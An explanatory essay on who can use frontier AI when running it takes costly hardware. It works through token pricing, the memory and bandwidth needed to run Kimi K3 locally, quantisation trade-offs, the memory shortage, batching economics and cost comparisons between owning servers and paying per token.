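# Who benefits from frontier AI when running it takes expensive hardware

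## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. In 2026 the best-known examples are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which take in text and produce text, including working computer code. They run on specialised and expensive computers in data centres. Some commentators expect advanced AI to spread as email and broadband did, while others expect most of it to stay with people and companies that can pay for a lot of it.

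Kimi K3, a model not far behind the frontier, is free to download, but the machines that can run it cost several hundred thousand dollars. Chatbots also run on expensive machines, yet most people who use them pay nothing. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers.

### Tokens, weights and where a model runs

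Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* gives the usual rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter comes to about 1,000 tokens. Companies measure use in tokens and often charge per million of them, which is why Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) likens them to units of electricity. The comparison is loose because a kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy, while different models divide text into tokens differently. Ward (2026) also estimates in *Tokens* that the price of a token varies fifty-fold or more, depending on whether the machine produces it, processes it for the first time or reuses stored work.

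A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns the tokens it receives into the tokens it produces. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training is the long and costly process that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, describes inference as a marginal cost, which rises with every answer, and training as a fixed cost, which stays the same however many people use the model. Evans cites reports of gross margins of 40 to 50% on inference, but those margins leave out the cost of training the next model, which currently far exceeds revenue. Users can ask a question without paying for a training run, but the developer has to recover that money from somebody, which gives it a reason to want many customers.

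Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, subject to a licence. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so customers can use the models only through the developer or its partners.

Where a model runs is a separate question from whether its weights are open. Local deployment means running a model on hardware that the user owns or controls. Hosted inference means using it on someone else's machines, whether by paying per token, subscribing, viewing advertisements or using a free service. Any company with the right hardware can host an open-weight model and sell answers from it, although people often assume that "open" means "at home". According to Michigan Public, OpenRouter, a service for software developers, offers hundreds of models from many companies through one interface. Someone who lacks the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3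 may still be able to use it for a fee.

### One question, from a phone and back

Suppose someone types a thirty-word question about curling tomato leaves into a chatbot on a phone. The question is about 40 tokens long. The app sends it over the internet to a data centre, usually with any earlier messages in the conversation and some standing instructions from the company. The phone does almost no computing, so a cheap one gets the same answer as an expensive one.

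A server at the data centre checks whether the person pays, whether any of the day's allowance remains, and which model the account may use. Software then splits the text into tokens and passes them to a machine that already holds the model's weights in the memory of several chips.

The machine processes the whole question and calculates how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds, and in each round the machine reads a large quantity of weights from memory. Many current models also produce intermediate working before the visible answer, which adds rounds. The server sends the tokens back as they appear, and the phone displays them as words.

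The British journalist James O'Malley writes in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026) that something like an entire rack of computers is briefly dedicated to each query. The size is about right, and no household has a rack, but the same machine normally processes many people's queries at once.

The cost of the answer is tiny by comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying an average of about 68 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the 440 tokens in the tomato question and its answer cost about three hundredths of a cent. This estimate is low, because the average includes a lot of cheap reused text, and Ward says newly produced text costs about five times as much as text the model takes in. But even at thirty times the average rate, the answer would cost about a cent.

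### The exclusion argument

Asia Times (2026) argues strongly that hardware costs will shut most people out of frontier AI. The BlackBerry, email and broadband all began as office privileges and then spread to nearly everyone. AI companies implied that AI would spread the same way when they launched with generous free tiers. According to the article, they are now breaking that promise because computing capacity is scarce in a way that email never was, and the result will be lasting "token inequality".

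Reduced to its steps, the exclusion argument runs as follows.

1. The strongest models run only on hardware that few people can buy.
2. Whoever cannot buy the hardware cannot use the model on useful terms.
3. Whoever cannot use the model does not gain from it.

Therefore, only the wealthy gain from the strongest models.

If all three premises hold, and the few who can buy the hardware are the wealthy, the conclusion follows. Premise 1 looks plausible, but it settles less than it seems to. Many people who could never buy an airliner can still fly, because airlines sell seats. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that nobody sells access to frontier AI, or that the access is too expensive or too scarce to be worth having. Much depends on the words "on useful terms". A defender of the argument can grant that free chatbots exist and reply that they offer weaker models with tight limits. The dispute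 is then about how much weaker the models are and how tight the limits are, which evidence can settle.

A different weakness of premise 3 is that people can benefit from a model they never use. A patient may get a better diagnosis because the doctor consulted one, and a shopper may pay less because a supplier used one to cut its costs. People can also use a model and gain nothing. If two applicants for one job both use AI to prepare, the one with the better model may win. The winner's gain is a positional benefit, meaning that it depends on having better AI than a rival. Showing that most people can use good models would therefore not fully answer those who worry about inequality.

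The evidence on premise 1 is the price of the machines and the time frontier ability takes to reach cheap models and home computers. For premise 2, it is why sharing a machine costs less than owning one, what hosted models cost to use, and what free users, subscribers and approved customers get. For premise 3, it is figures on who uses AI and who gains from it. The proposals to widen access address whatever problem remains.

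### Wheeler's "token divide"

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gives a more careful version of the worry in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026). He warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to "intelligence itself". This claim doesn't need premise 1, because it could be true even if everyone rented the hardware rather than owning it.

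It also responds to the optimists' best evidence, the fall in prices. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. More recently, the 68-cent average that Fortune reported was about 41% lower than the price in March.

AI prices can fall without closing the gap between small and large buyers. Suppose a household spends $20 a month on AI and a law firm spends $20,000. If the price of a token drops tenfold and neither changes its budget, both get ten times as many tokens, and the firm still gets a thousand times as many as the household. The household is better off than before, but no better matched against the firm if they ever face each other in a dispute. The firm may well raise its budget as new uses become worthwhile, since Altman said in the same remark that lower prices lead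 to much more use.

Wheeler's other writing puts the blame mainly on market power. In remarks published in January by Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, Wheeler (2026) argued that computing capacity begins as a technical advantage and quickly becomes a barrier to competition, through means such as preferential access, bundled services, long contracts and opaque pricing. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), his Brookings essay of the same month, describes how the large technology companies grew up on an open internet, built closed businesses on top of it and now want the same position in AI. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with some of the startups that pay to use their models, and could hold those startups back through price, speed or quality of service.

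This diagnosis explains how average prices could fall while some customers still got a bad deal. It fits firms better than households, because a startup that depends on a competitor's model is clearly exposed, while it is harder to see how the same mechanism would hurt someone asking about tomato leaves. Recent price drops also suggest that AI companies lack a secure moat. Fortune reported that between 1 August and early September, the average price businesses paid OpenAI fell by 38%, to 48 cents per million tokens, and Anthropic's fell by 22%, to 90 cents, while Chinese companies fought a price war of their own. Such competition may not last, but for now it is a reason to treat the moat as a prediction.

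### Five meanings of access

People who disagree about access to AI often mean different things by "access". The narrowest meaning is owning the machine. Someone who has both the hardware and a copy of the weights doesn't depend on any company's prices or policies, and nobody can switch the model off. That independence has some practical value. In June 2026, according to Axios, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable model offline around the world for nearly three weeks, even for paying customers.

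Affording the price is much easier. Caribou counts six ways in which people get computing power for AI. Two are direct purchases, by the token for developers and by the month for consumers. In the other four, the payment is hidden or absent. Having no money therefore doesn't rule out using AI, although it may rule out the better versions. Caribou expects the next divide to be in the quality of the AI people get, as well as in whether they get any.

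People who can afford a model may also need its developer's permission to use it. When Axios surveyed the field in July 2026, Anthropic was restricting Mythos, a more powerful relative of Fable, to a small number of trusted organisations, so even a billionaire with no connection to them could not buy a subscription.

Quota is the amount of use that a plan allows. O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and still runs out, sometimes for hours or days. The next tier offers five times the allowance for $100 a month, and he says he could pay that only by giving up other things. Kevin Frazier, writing for Tech Policy Press, warns of a "tokenocracy" and imagines a shop owner whose free chatbot times out after five exchanges. Both cases show that someone with an account and a working model can still be unable to finish a job. They don't show how often ordinary people hit a limit, because the shop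 owner is invented and O'Malley describes himself as a heavy user.

The last meaning is being able to use the tool well. Axios claims that even where frontier AI is free, most people don't know what to do with it, and notes that Americans use chatbots mostly for basic searches. They may lack the skill to do more, or most of them may have few tasks that call for it. Du and Turner Lee (2025), in *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion*, consider a more basic problem, which is that some people lack a reliable connection or basic digital skills. They note that in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew $2.75 billion in funding meant to help with those problems.

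The exclusion argument moves from who owns the machine to who benefits, and it is easy to overlook the other four meanings in between. They also need different remedies. For example, cheaper chips would not have given anyone access to Mythos, and a bigger allowance does little for someone who has no idea what to ask.

### The opportunity-cost argument

A separate objection is that the money spent on AI computing should go to more urgent problems, where it would do more good. This is the opportunity-cost argument; the opportunity cost of a resource is the value of its best alternative use. The sums are large enough to make the objection serious. In his January remarks, Wheeler cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the world will spend $5.2 trillion on new AI data centres by 2030. Wide access would weaken the argument by raising the value of what the money buys, but even if everyone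 could use the best models for free, the same money might still save more lives elsewhere.

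## What it takes to run a frontier-size model on your own hardware

Premise 1 of the exclusion argument is that the strongest models run only on hardware few people can buy. This is hard to test on the very strongest models because they are closed, so outsiders can't run them on any hardware. The closest available test is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

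### Memory decides whether the model loads

To answer at a useful speed, a machine needs all of a model's weights in fast memory. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. The published files are somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI servers, measured them at 1,561 GB in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Runpod, a competitor, explains that some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight and that the 4-bit weights come with extra scaling numbers.

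The fast memory is usually on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic AI models need. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 GB of it, so twelve H200s would just hold K3's weights. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, also arrives at twelve.

In practice, running K3 takes sixteen of these chips. Manufacturers sell them in servers of eight, and the usual way of splitting a model also requires each chip to take an equal share. Hyperstack notes that the number of chips must divide both 96 and 7,168, two of K3's internal dimensions. Sixteen divides both, but twelve doesn't divide 7,168. vLLM is widely used free software for running models, and its guide, *Kimi K3*, also uses two servers for its H200 set-up.

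Newer accelerators have more memory. Runpod ran K3 on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, which have 2,304 GB in total. A server with eight of the slightly older B200s has 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little to load the model.

A machine also needs memory beyond the weights because it stores some intermediate results for every token in a conversation. Long documents and additional users need more of it. Runpod limited its server to 128,000 tokens, although K3 can handle about a million. Hyperstack advertises the full million on 32 older H100 accelerators, but its published log shows room for only about 140,000 tokens at once. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many customers efficiently, but one or two servers are enough for a small office.

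### Why mixture-of-experts doesn't help with memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces computation. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and a component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), both list 104 billion weights used per token, which is less than 4% of the total.

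The router chooses experts again at every layer for every token, and the next token may need any of them. All 896 must therefore stay quickly accessible, even though most are idle at any moment. K3 needs about as much computation per token as a conventional model with 104 billion weights, but it needs memory for all 2.8 trillion of its own weights.

### Bandwidth decides how fast it answers

Each time the machine produces a token, it has to read the active weights from memory. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second, therefore sets a speed limit for a single user:

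tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Featherless estimates the maximum speed of a server that keeps K3 in ordinary memory. For each token, the server must read 104 billion active weights, which take up 52 GB at half a byte each. With memory that delivers 576 GB per second, it could generate at most 11 tokens a second, and Featherless expects the real speed to be well below that.

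Even 11 tokens a second is too high for the files that Moonshot published, because the 52 GB figure is correct only if every active weight takes up 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of the model, lists the parts that stay at 16 bits and the size of each layer. Each expert has about 33 million weights, so the 16 experts active in each of 92 layers have about 49 billion in total. At slightly over 4 bits each, those weights take up about 26 GB. The other 55 billion active weights are the same for every token, and at 16 bits each they take up about 111 GB. The machine therefore reads about 137 GB per token, which lowers the limit to about 4 tokens a second.

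Before Moonshot published the details of K3, outsiders estimated that about 50 billion of its weights were active, and people still cite that figure. The same sum shows that the estimate is roughly right for the chosen experts but leaves out the other active weights.

Accelerators cost so much partly because their memory is fast. Nvidia rates one H200 at 4,800 GB per second, more than eight times the bandwidth of the whole server in Featherless's example. A data centre can also serve many customers at once with a single read of the weights, which a household can't.

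### What quantisation costs in quality

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits. Many developers publish models at 16 bits per weight, and users then shrink them to 8 or 4 with little loss of quality. Moonshot already made most of that reduction in K3 by training the model to work with 4-bit experts, so any further shrinking starts from the published 1.56 TB.

Unsloth makes compressed versions of open-weight models. Its guide *Kimi K3* measures how often the compressed model and the original rank the same token as most likely.

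| Version | Size | Average bits per weight | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | – |
| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 1.7 | 79% |

Unsloth calls the last column accuracy, which is misleading because the figure can make a version look worse or better than it is. A different token, such as a synonym, may be just as good. But a long programming task takes many thousands of tokens, and one bad choice can spoil the ones that follow. Featherless considers the 861 GB version the smallest worth running and says the 1-bit versions get noticeably worse at writing code and using tools. It publishes no measurements for this, and it makes its money from people who decide not to run K3 themselves.

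The method of compression matters as well as the size. Unsloth tested another group's 619 GB version and found it far worse than its own 594 GB one. On *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, one user offers a version of only 330 GB, or less than one bit per weight. The user reports that it matches the original on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and falls from 85% to 79% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. If that held up on harder work, K3 would fit on a single large desktop. But the user hasn't disclosed the method, and short tests are weak evidence of how the model would do on long tasks. Unsloth was still investigating whether it could get below about 550 GB without damaging the model.

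### What the machines cost

Featherless puts the price of a server with eight H200s at $320,000 to $420,000, with $370,000 as typical. Running K3 at full quality takes two of these servers, so the hardware costs about $740,000 before electricity, cooling, networking and someone to look after it.

Renting avoids the purchase but is expensive to keep up. Three different set-ups cost about the same:

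| Rented hardware | Price per hour | Per month, running constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s, median price (Featherless) | $69 | $50,000 |
| 8 B300s (Runpod) | $72 | $53,000 |
| 32 H100s, spot price (Hyperstack) | $64 | $47,000 |

The spot price is a discounted rate for spare capacity, which Hyperstack can take back when other customers need it. Buying two H200 servers costs as much as renting them for about 15 months at the median rate, ignoring running costs.

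Many more people can afford to rent the hardware for an evening. Downloading the files and starting the model on Runpod takes about an hour, so three hours of use would cost about $290, plus a charge for storage. That is expensive for a chat, but a researcher or a small firm could test the complete model without buying hardware.

### Attempts on desktop machines

Hobbyists have tried to run K3 for much less. Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, made the fastest of the desktop attempts described below. According to MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, he connected four of Apple's Mac Studio desktops, each with 512 GB of memory, and ran a compressed 817 GB version of K3 across them. The machines cost about $16,000 each, or about $64,000 in total. MindStudio wrongly describes the original model as 8-bit, but the 817 GB figure is consistent with the memory use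 it reports for the four machines.

Other people have combined server memory with a couple of graphics cards. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's test of a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of memory and two Nvidia RTX 5090 cards. 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a slower attempt on a workstation with 512 GB.

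The cheapest machine was a laptop, a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The developers of a program called WASTE explain how they ran K3 on it in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. WASTE keeps in memory the parts of the model that every token uses and fetches the chosen experts from the laptop's solid-state drive as they are needed.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Time for a 400-token answer |
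|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 512 GB and two RTX 6000s | 0.23 | 29 minutes |
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB | about 0.33 | 20 minutes |
| Home server, 768 GB and two RTX 5090s | about 4 | 100 seconds |
| Four Mac Studios, 2,048 GB | 14.7 | 27 seconds |
| Hosted K3 at launch | 62 | 6 seconds |

The times in the last column are for an answer as long as the one about tomato leaves. They are optimistic because they leave out the reasoning that K3 always writes before it answers. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add almost six minutes on the Macs and more than four hours on the laptop.

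Bandwidth explains most of these results. The laptop reads about 17 GB of expert data per token from a drive that delivers about 13 GB per second, so reading alone takes more than a second per token. With an external USB drive, each token took about 13 seconds. The workstation was slower than the laptop, probably because it didn't have enough memory to hold the model and used its disk less efficiently.

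The Macs have a different bottleneck, most likely the time they spend exchanging results over cables. Apple rates the M3 Ultra chip's memory bandwidth at 819 GB per second, so four of these chips should manage at least 24 tokens a second even with the uncompressed model, but they fell well short of that. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, an earlier test by Creative Strategies, found that Kimi K2, a trillion-weight predecessor of K3, went from 5 to 25 tokens a second when Apple introduced a faster way for linked Macs to share data.

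Ziskind also had the Macs build a web application, which took about four hours. A cloud service finished the same job in about 15 minutes, but it used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. Hosted K3 produces tokens only about four times as fast as the Macs, which can't account for a sixteenfold difference. Part of the rest is probably the time the Macs spent processing input, which they did at 238 tokens a second, because a coding program has to process a lot of the same text again.

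Some cheaper machines have been proposed but not built. One user on Moonshot AI's page proposed a machine with 1.5 TB of second-hand server memory for $6,000 to $9,000 and predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second. The plan relied on the old estimate of 50 billion active weights, and other users said its memory prices were far too low.

Premise 1 therefore needs a small amendment. Anyone with a good laptop can run a model close to the frontier, but very slowly. Hardware that runs it at a comfortable speed costs about $64,000 for a compressed version and several hundred thousand dollars for the original, and few households can afford either.

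### What fits on an ordinary desktop

The same arithmetic gives much better results for smaller models. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14 GB, which leaves room for long documents. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth at 1,792 GB per second, so such a model can generate at most almost 130 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads.

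Models of this size can do useful work. When the WASTE developers published their program, one sceptical user had Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B check whether it was malware. The model wrote a long review that found no malware and noted that WASTE's compression degrades K3.

Desktops with 128 GB can hold about 200 billion weights at 4 bits, but their memory is often slower. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, reads 273 GB per second, so the 27-billion-weight model would run there at 20 tokens a second at most. A mixture-of-experts model suits this kind of machine better. With 10 billion of its 200 billion weights active, it would read only 5 GB per token and could reach about 55 tokens a second, despite being seven times larger.

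Older hardware can also reach respectable speeds. On the same page as the $6,000 plan, one user reports running a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, at about 15 tokens a second on second-hand server processors, and at more than 30 with two RTX 3090 graphics cards from 2020. Another reports more than 55 tokens a second from an 80-billion-weight model on Nvidia V100s, data-centre cards from 2017.

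Fetching experts from disk lets small machines run larger models. Willison (2026) collected examples in March, including a model with 397 billion weights running on a laptop with 48 GB of memory. The same model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. The WASTE developers ran Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model, at almost 9 tokens a second using 8 GB of memory.

These models are weaker than K3, but they are still useful, and running one takes a gaming computer rather than a server room.

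### The memory shortage

For decades, buyers could expect memory to get cheaper every few years. The AI boom has reversed that, at least for now. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's computer memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI accelerators. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes much more factory capacity than a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and data-centre companies will pay more for it. Data centres also buy ordinary memory in huge quantities. One of Runpod's B300 servers has as much accelerator memory as 18 desktops with 128 GB each, and a single data centre can contain thousands of such servers.

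Memory manufacturers have therefore shifted towards data centres, leaving less memory for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

One user on K3's Hugging Face page puts a 32 GB module of current server memory at $1,000 or more, which makes 1.5 TB cost about $50,000. Another has seen second-hand 128 GB modules for around $2,000, or about $24,000 for the same total. Even 128 GB modules of the older generation of memory, which the $6,000 plan relied on, cost almost as much. These are individual reports, and they differ by a factor of two, but at either price the memory would cost far more than the rest of the machine in that plan.

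Complete computers have become more expensive too. Nvidia launched the DGX Spark at $3,999 in October 2025. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's page, a user calculates that 16 of them, enough to hold K3, would cost a little over $100,000, and says the price is still rising. That is more than $6,000 each, although the total may include networking equipment.

The same user notes that the 512 GB Mac Studio is no longer on sale and that resellers charge so much for it that the DGX Sparks would be cheaper. MindStudio also describes it as discontinued, with no clear price for a successor. A newcomer therefore can't simply buy Ziskind's set-up, the fastest of the desktop attempts above.

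New memory factories take years to build, so supply can't respond quickly. In late 2025 Micron expected the shortage to last beyond 2026. The data centres that run hosted AI are therefore pushing up the price of the main alternative, running models on your own hardware.

### Reasons to run a model locally anyway

Some people would run a model locally even if it cost more than using a hosted one, and the clearest reason is privacy. A doctor who summarises patient notes on a computer in the surgery doesn't have to trust an AI company's promises about what it stores. Renting a server gives only part of this protection, because the text still goes to someone else's machine.

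People who run an open-weight model themselves also have more control over it. They are safe from interruptions like Fable's in June, and they can train the model further on their own material and decide which requests it should refuse. This freedom has legal limits. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence rather than a standard open-source one, so a company would need to read the terms before building a product on it.

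Local models also work without an internet connection, for example on a ship or in a remote clinic. Small models offer this, along with privacy and most kinds of control, just as huge ones do. Someone who mainly wants to keep documents confidential is probably better off buying a graphics card to run a 27-billion-weight model than $64,000 worth of Macs to run a compressed K3.

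## Why sharing a machine costs less than owning one

One person chatting with Kimi K3 would leave $740,000 worth of servers almost idle. The same servers can answer many people at once for little more than it costs to answer one, so a company can sell each person access for far less than the price of the hardware. If companies do this on decent terms, people who can't buy the machine can still use the model, and premise 2 of the exclusion argument is false.

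### One reading of the weights, many users

Reading the weights for a token takes much longer than doing the arithmetic, so with a single user the processors are idle most of the time. Batching uses that idle time by fetching each weight once and applying it to the next token of every conversation in the batch.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the simplest case, a conventional model on one chip with short conversations. Each round produces one token per user and takes the larger of two times:

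- reading time = size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × number of users ÷ operations per second

Reading the model's weights from memory takes the same time for one user as for a hundred. Doubling the number of users therefore halves the cost per token, until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With 16-bit weights on Nvidia's H100, that happens at about 300 users. Beyond that, each extra user adds as much work as the last, so the cost per token stops falling.

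Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, went through the same reasoning in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*. He said that without batching the economics can be "a thousand times worse". Sharing also causes little delay. Pope says the machine starts a new batch about every 20 milliseconds, like trains leaving on a schedule, and takes whichever requests have arrived by then. A request that just misses one batch waits about 20 milliseconds for the next.

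Mixture-of-experts models need more users before sharing pays off fully, because two people's tokens rarely need the same experts. Erdil's formula for this, applied to the sizes of K3's weights and assuming that the router uses all experts equally often, gives these figures:

| Users in the batch | Weights read per round | Weights read per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 306 GB | 38 GB |
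| 64 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 512 | 1,560 GB | 3 GB |

With 512 users, the machine reads nearly the whole model in every round, but the amount it reads per user is about 1/45 of what it reads for a lone user.

The other limit is memory. Each conversation needs its own, so the machine can serve fewer users when conversations are long, and it also has to read the stored results back for every new token. In the coding sessions that vLLM (2026) used for a test in September, the typical request contained 142,000 tokens of input and produced only 444 tokens of output. Sixteen Nvidia GB300 chips running K3 served 48 such sessions at once, each at about 60 tokens a second. That is far fewer than 512, but sharing still cut the hourly cost from $37 for the whole machine to 77 cents per session.

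The cost per token can fall steeply as a machine handles more conversations at once. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running Kimi K2.6, an older model, on Nvidia's GB200 at 71 cents per million tokens with about 27 simultaneous conversations, 33 cents with 167, and 6 cents with about 1,200. People get faster answers when there are fewer conversations at once, and AI companies sell that speed. According to the podcast, some coding tools offer a fast mode that is 2.5 times as fast for six times the price.

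A cloud provider can combine requests from many people, while a device with one owner seldom has enough to combine (*Minions*, 2025).

### Paying for idle hours

Batching lowers the cost of a busy machine, but an owner also pays for the hours when nobody uses it. Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that goes into useful work, and it enters the cost like this:

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

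At 50% utilisation each token costs twice as much as at full load, and at 5% it costs twenty times as much.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how load affects the cost of running models on H100 chips. At full load with a small Llama model, an H100 rented at $6.98 an hour produced 6,238 tokens a second, or about 22 million an hour, at a cost of 31 cents per million tokens. With one request a second, the chip ran at 4% of capacity and the cost rose to $7.60 per million tokens. Across three models and various loads, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25. At the top of that range, an old open-weight model cost slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

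A chip that handles just one request a second answers 86,400 a day. A household that rented the same chip around the clock for a hundred answers a day would pay about $6,500 per million tokens.

Full utilisation isn't a sensible target either. Raising the load from 25 to 100 requests a second in Patil's test cut the cost only from 37 to 31 cents, while the typical wait for the first word rose from 0.1 seconds to more than 2.5. Patil switched off some common ways of reusing work, so a well-tuned service would probably do better at moderate loads. Tuning would hardly matter at very low loads, where the cost is mostly rent for an idle chip.

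### A test with 64 coding tasks

*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a July 2026 study by the Belgian research institute imec, compared owning, renting and paying by the token on the same work. Imec gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming problems. It ran the agent with three open-weight models on four machines, and with Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API, a hosted service that software can call for a fee per token. It also raised the number of simultaneous sessions to find out how many people could work on each machine before it became annoyingly slow.

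| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Comfortable number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | DGX Spark desktop | 37.1% | 1, and slow |
| Qwen3.6 | One H200 | 37.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | 63.3% | 8 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's API | 62.5% | – |

GLM-5.2 and Opus did equally well, with a difference of about half a task. But GLM-5.2 was hard to serve. With eight sessions it was already three times slower than Opus, and the machine's output stopped growing at about sixteen. The two smaller models handled more than 32 sessions before their performance collapsed. imec blames the software's default settings and says tuning can sometimes double what a machine can handle. Specialist hosts do this tuning for a living, which gives them a further advantage over a company with one server.

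The costs below are for running all 64 tasks once. The purchase price is spread over five years.

| Model | API | Owned, always busy | Owned, busy 30% of the time | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.43 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $2.13 | $1.90 | $6.33 | $7.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | $92 | $13.84 | $46.12 | $71.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $98 | – | – | – |

The break-even points follow from the first two columns of costs. Running DeepSeek's model costs $1.90 if the machine is always busy, and $1.90 divided by the utilisation if it isn't. To match the API's $2.13, the machine has to be busy 89% of the time ($1.90 ÷ $2.13), day and night, for five years. For GLM-5.2, it has to be busy only 15% of the time ($13.84 ÷ $92).

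The gap between 89% and 15% has more to do with how APIs charge for repeated text than with hardware. Up to 98% of a coding agent's input is text it has already sent to the model. DeepSeek charges very little for this repeated text, but Alibaba's list price for Qwen3.6 had no such discount. As a result, Qwen3.6, the weakest model in the test, cost 27 times as much through its API as the better DeepSeek model. Any comparison between owning hardware and using an API therefore also depends on the provider's prices and the kind of work being done.

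Offices are rarely busy enough to reach 89% utilisation. Programmers in one time zone use almost nothing at night and a lot in mid-afternoon, and the company has to buy enough hardware for the afternoon. imec cites average utilisation of 15 to 22% for machines that serve companies' own developers, and considers 25 to 35% generous even for a well-run one. A host with customers on several continents can use the same machines to serve one country in the afternoon while it is night in another.

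imec left out electricity and maintenance because they vary so much between organisations. For the DeepSeek machine, electricity alone could decide the matter. Nvidia rates an H200 at up to 700 watts, so four of them could use about 1.4 kilowatt-hours during the 31-minute run. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour that adds 22 cents, which uses up almost the whole margin. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, put the average price for European businesses at about 27 cents, and at that rate the machine couldn't beat the API even if it never stopped.

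GLM-5.2 leaves a larger margin for extra costs. Electricity for its eight chips would raise the break-even point from 15% to 19% at most. A bigger concern is that imec calculated all these costs at the cheapest load for each machine rather than the most comfortable one for users, so the 15% compares slow work on the company's own server with faster work through the API. The company would also have to pay staff. With steady demand, it could still save money by running GLM-5.2 itself, but judging by imec's figures, it would have to spend about $360,000 on a machine that serves eight people at a time.

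### An earlier estimate, and what it assumed

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, asked in September 2025 how long a company would take to recover the price of its hardware. Their model amounts to this:

months to break even = price of the hardware ÷ (monthly API bill for the same tokens − monthly electricity bill)

They assumed that the hardware runs at full speed for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and that a third of the tokens are input. They left out staff and maintenance. The results ranged from 0.3 to 69.3 months, depending on the model and the API it replaced.

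The longest break-even period is for Kimi K2, on hardware costing $240,000. That hardware could process about 507 million tokens a month, for which OpenAI would have charged about $3,600 with GPT-5. The shortest is for a model with 32 billion weights on a $2,000 graphics card. The card's monthly output would have cost about $7,000 at the prices of Claude 4 Opus, which were then $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

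These results are now mostly outdated. Anthropic charges a third as much for the current Opus 5, which alone triples the shortest period, and the memory shortage has made hardware more expensive. The assumed share of output is also too high for coding agents, whose requests are almost entirely input. Since output costs more than input, this assumption inflates the API bill and makes owning look better.

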